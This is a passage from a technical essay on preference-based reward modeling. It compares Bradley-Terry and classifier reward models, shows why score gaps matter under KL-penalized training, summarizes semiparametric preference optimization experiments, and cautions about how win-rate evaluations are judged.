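Prompt-dependent noise and random sensitivity both start from the logit curve. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, ask whether a reward model needs to predict choice probabilities. If a developer generates ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score, any scores that rank the answers correctly will select the same one, regardless of the size of its lead. They call this property order consistency.

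Training can recover the correct order of responses even when it assumes the wrong noise curve. If everyone shares the same utilities and chooses the better response more than half the time, the best prediction for each pair is that the better response will win. Scores that correctly predict as many labels as possible therefore put the responses in the right order, whether the true curve is logistic, normal or something else. The sign estimator uses the same idea, which can fail when tastes differ and the goal is average utility.

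Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier on individual responses, without linking the two responses in a pair. The classifier predicts whether a response won its comparison, and its log odds serve as the reward score. If response A beats response B 73% of the time, the classifier and Bradley–Terry both correctly rank A higher, but the classifier gives A log odds of 1 and B log odds of −1, for a gap of 2, while Bradley–Terry gives a gap of 1.

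The classifier also requires responses to be compared with opponents of similar quality. A good answer compared mostly with excellent ones may win less often than a mediocre answer compared with terrible ones. Bradley–Terry adjusts for the opponent's quality, but the classifier has no information about the opponent.

The researchers compared the approaches in more than 12,000 training runs, covering six language models, two datasets, six levels of annotation noise and several ways of generating and pairing responses. They conclude that classification-based reward models are an effective alternative. But setting the noise level requires generating or altering the labels, so these runs test how well each method tolerates a chosen kind of noise. They don't show which kind human annotators produce.

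Sun and colleagues also suggest comparing answers to different prompts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this makes the utility gaps larger on average and annotators make fewer errors. For example, if quality varies as much between prompts as within them, annotators might be right 78% of the time instead of 73%. This assumes people can compare a poem with a tax answer as precisely as they compare two poems. Some of the extra accuracy would come from differences between prompts, which don't help a developer choose between two answers to the same question.

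### When the gaps matter

When reinforcement learning penalizes moving away from the starting model, the reward model must get the gaps between answers' scores right as well as their order, because the size of each gap determines how much the model changes. Suppose a medical question and a greeting each have two possible answers, A and B, which the starting model writes equally often. B is worth 0 in both cases, while A is worth 3 for the medical question and 0.3 for the greeting. A reward model that scores A at 1 for the medical question and 0.99 for the greeting, and B at 0 for both, has the order right but makes the two gaps almost equal.

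Trained on the true values with a penalty weight of 1, the model writes A 95% of the time for the medical question and 57% of the time for the greeting. Trained on the distorted scores, with the penalty adjusted so that the model changes by the same total amount, it writes A about 84% of the time for both. The average value falls from 1.52 to 1.39 because too much of that change goes to the greeting.

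Training with the penalty can work even if the scores are wrong in some ways. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the result. If the developer fixes the permitted distance from the starting model, multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change it either. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows how to learn scores with the right relative gaps without assuming a particular choice curve.

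Researchers can use chains of comparisons to estimate the curve that relates utility gaps to choice shares. Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If the same rising curve applies to every pair, these two gaps are equal, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. If people choose A over C 80% of the time, the curve passes through 70% at a gap of one unit and 80% at two. The logit rule would predict 84.5% for A over C, so a method that assumes this rule has to distort the gaps to fit the labels.

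Suppose two sets of scores fit the choices equally well using different curves. A rising function m then converts the gaps in one set into the gaps in the other. In both sets, the gap between responses A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so m(u + v) must equal m(u) + m(v). If the possible comparisons are varied enough, m can only multiply every gap by a constant, so the two sets differ only in scale. This result assumes that the same curve applies to all pairs. If precision varies between prompts or people have different tastes, the method may wrongly attribute the effect of those differences to the shape of the curve.

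Kallus tested three versions of the method on simulated labels. Each run used 1,000 comparisons, and the true curve was the average of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. An annotator who favours whichever response appears first would produce a curve like this if the responses were shown in random order. At the largest shift, a gap of 1 gives the better response only a 56% chance of winning, while a gap of 2 gives it 94%.

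| Method | How it handles the curve | Result as the true curve moves away from logistic |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Assumes it is logistic | Gets worse |
| RSPO | Ranks pairs against other pairs, using a logistic loss | Gets worse, but tolerates small departures |
| PSPO | Fits the best rising curve during training | Stays roughly steady, at a lower level |
| OSPO | Estimates win rates by averaging over similar score gaps | Best at every shift |

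All the methods did well when the true curve was logistic. Kallus ran a second experiment with Qwen3, a language model, again using a known reward so that only the choice curve varied. These experiments show that assuming the wrong curve can harm training, and that a developer can avoid this without knowing the true curve. They don't measure how far human choices depart from the logistic curve.

### What a higher win rate leaves open

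A new noise model can improve training for reasons unrelated to how people choose. Reducing λ for a label reduces its influence on the network, which may prevent overfitting even if the label is accurate. Changing the sensitivity in DPO also affects how far the language model moves from its starting point. Researchers could test whether a learned prompt scale captures something about the prompts by shuffling the fitted values among the prompts and training again. If the gain remained, it would not have come from knowing which prompts were noisy. The random values of λ in the cognitive bias experiment served a similar purpose, but with constructed labels.

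The win rates in the experiments with human labels can also mislead, because they came from GPT models or from a reward model, which is itself trained on preference labels. A method could win more often by producing the style those models score highly, without describing annotators any better.

A better description of the labels doesn't guarantee better training either, as the driving-game experiments with partial return showed.

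A direct test of a noise model would compare its predicted probabilities with new human labels, including repeated judgments of the same pair. A noise model could fail that test even if a language model trained with it wins more comparisons.
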